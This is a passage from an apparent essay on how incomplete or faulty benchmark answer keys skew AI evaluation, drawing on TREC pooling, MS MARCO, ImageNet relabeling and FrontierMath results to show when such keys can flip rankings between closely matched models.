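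BRIE also shows how a short reference answer can favor models that answer briefly. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest recall, but its precision was only 0.43 because it included many facts that were not in the reference. In a random sample of 50 queries across the different systems, 99.2% of the facts in the responses were faithful to the patient's records, so most of the lost precision came from true statements. Busy doctors may well prefer shorter answers, so ranking models this way can be reasonable, as long as nobody reads the result as a ranking of truthfulness.

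### Earlier evidence from search engines and image labels

Researchers who evaluate search engines met the same problem decades ago. A collection may hold hundreds of thousands of documents, too many for people to judge for every query. The organizers of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations, therefore pool the top results from the participating systems, have people judge only those, and count every other document as irrelevant. In *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998), Justin Zobel concluded from TREC results that the judges had probably missed many relevant documents, which made recall look too high, but that comparisons between the systems appeared reliable.

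Pooling protects the ranking because the systems being compared contribute answers to the key. A later system that works differently has less protection, since correct answers it finds that are missing from the key count as errors. Most question-answering benchmarks put models in the same position as that later system. Their writers finish the key before the models answer, so the models that give the most correct but unlisted answers had no chance to contribute them.

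Pooling also works less well when the judgments are sparse. Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees, in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (2004), found that the usual measures were not robust to large gaps in the judgments. They proposed a measure that ignores unjudged documents and is based on how often a document judged irrelevant ranks above one judged relevant. Modern search datasets have far more queries but often only one labeled passage for each. Negar Arabzadeh and colleagues tested one of these, MS MARCO, in *Shallow Pooling for Sparse Labels* (2021). Crowd workers compared the labeled passage with the top result of a modern search model and preferred the model's result more often. A system that always put the labeled passage first would therefore have scored perfectly while giving people worse results. The researchers concluded that scores on the dataset might no longer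 reflect real improvements.

Each photograph in ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, originally had one label, although many show several objects. Lucas Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for *Are We Done with ImageNet?* (2020), allowing more than one per image, and rescored existing models. Recent models' gains were substantially smaller under the new labels than under the old. This suggests that some of the apparent progress came from learning the original labelers' habits, which can raise scores on a fixed key even if models don't get better at recognizing objects.

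### Close models and nearly solved benchmarks

Differences in which answers the keys reject can explain these results. FrontierMath's faults affected two models of very different strength almost equally, and the TREC pools drew on all the systems they compared. The ranking is more likely to change when rejections depend on something that differs between the models, such as the length of their answers, their wording or how many valid answers they know. Stronger models are often at a disadvantage, as Huang and colleagues found with programs that grade mathematics.

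A faulty key can also rank models well when a benchmark is new but badly once the leading models have nearly solved it. Suppose a benchmark has 950 sound questions and 50 with wrong keys. Model A answers 98% of the sound questions correctly and Model B 96%, so A leads by 931 to 912. If A matches five of the wrong keys and B matches 25, perhaps because the key was in B's training data, B wins by 937 to 936. If the models instead answered 60% and 40% of the sound questions correctly, A would lead by 190 questions, and the 50 faulty ones could not overturn that lead.

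FrontierMath had reached that stage by July 2026. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89% on Tiers 1 to 3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 87%, a difference of about six of the 285 private problems. If 3% of those problems still have faults, eight or nine are affected, enough to account for the whole gap. On Tier 4, Fable 5 was ahead by two problems out of 41.

Evaluators who only want to know which of two models is ahead can check whether a faulty key affects the order with fairly little work. A consistent grader gives both models the same mark when they give the same answer, so the order depends only on the questions they answered differently, including those on which both were marked wrong. If the models agree on 850 of 1,000 questions, a reviewer has to examine the other 150. This review can settle whether a narrow lead is real or comes from the key, but it won't show how often either model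 is right, and adding a third model would mean reviewing more questions.
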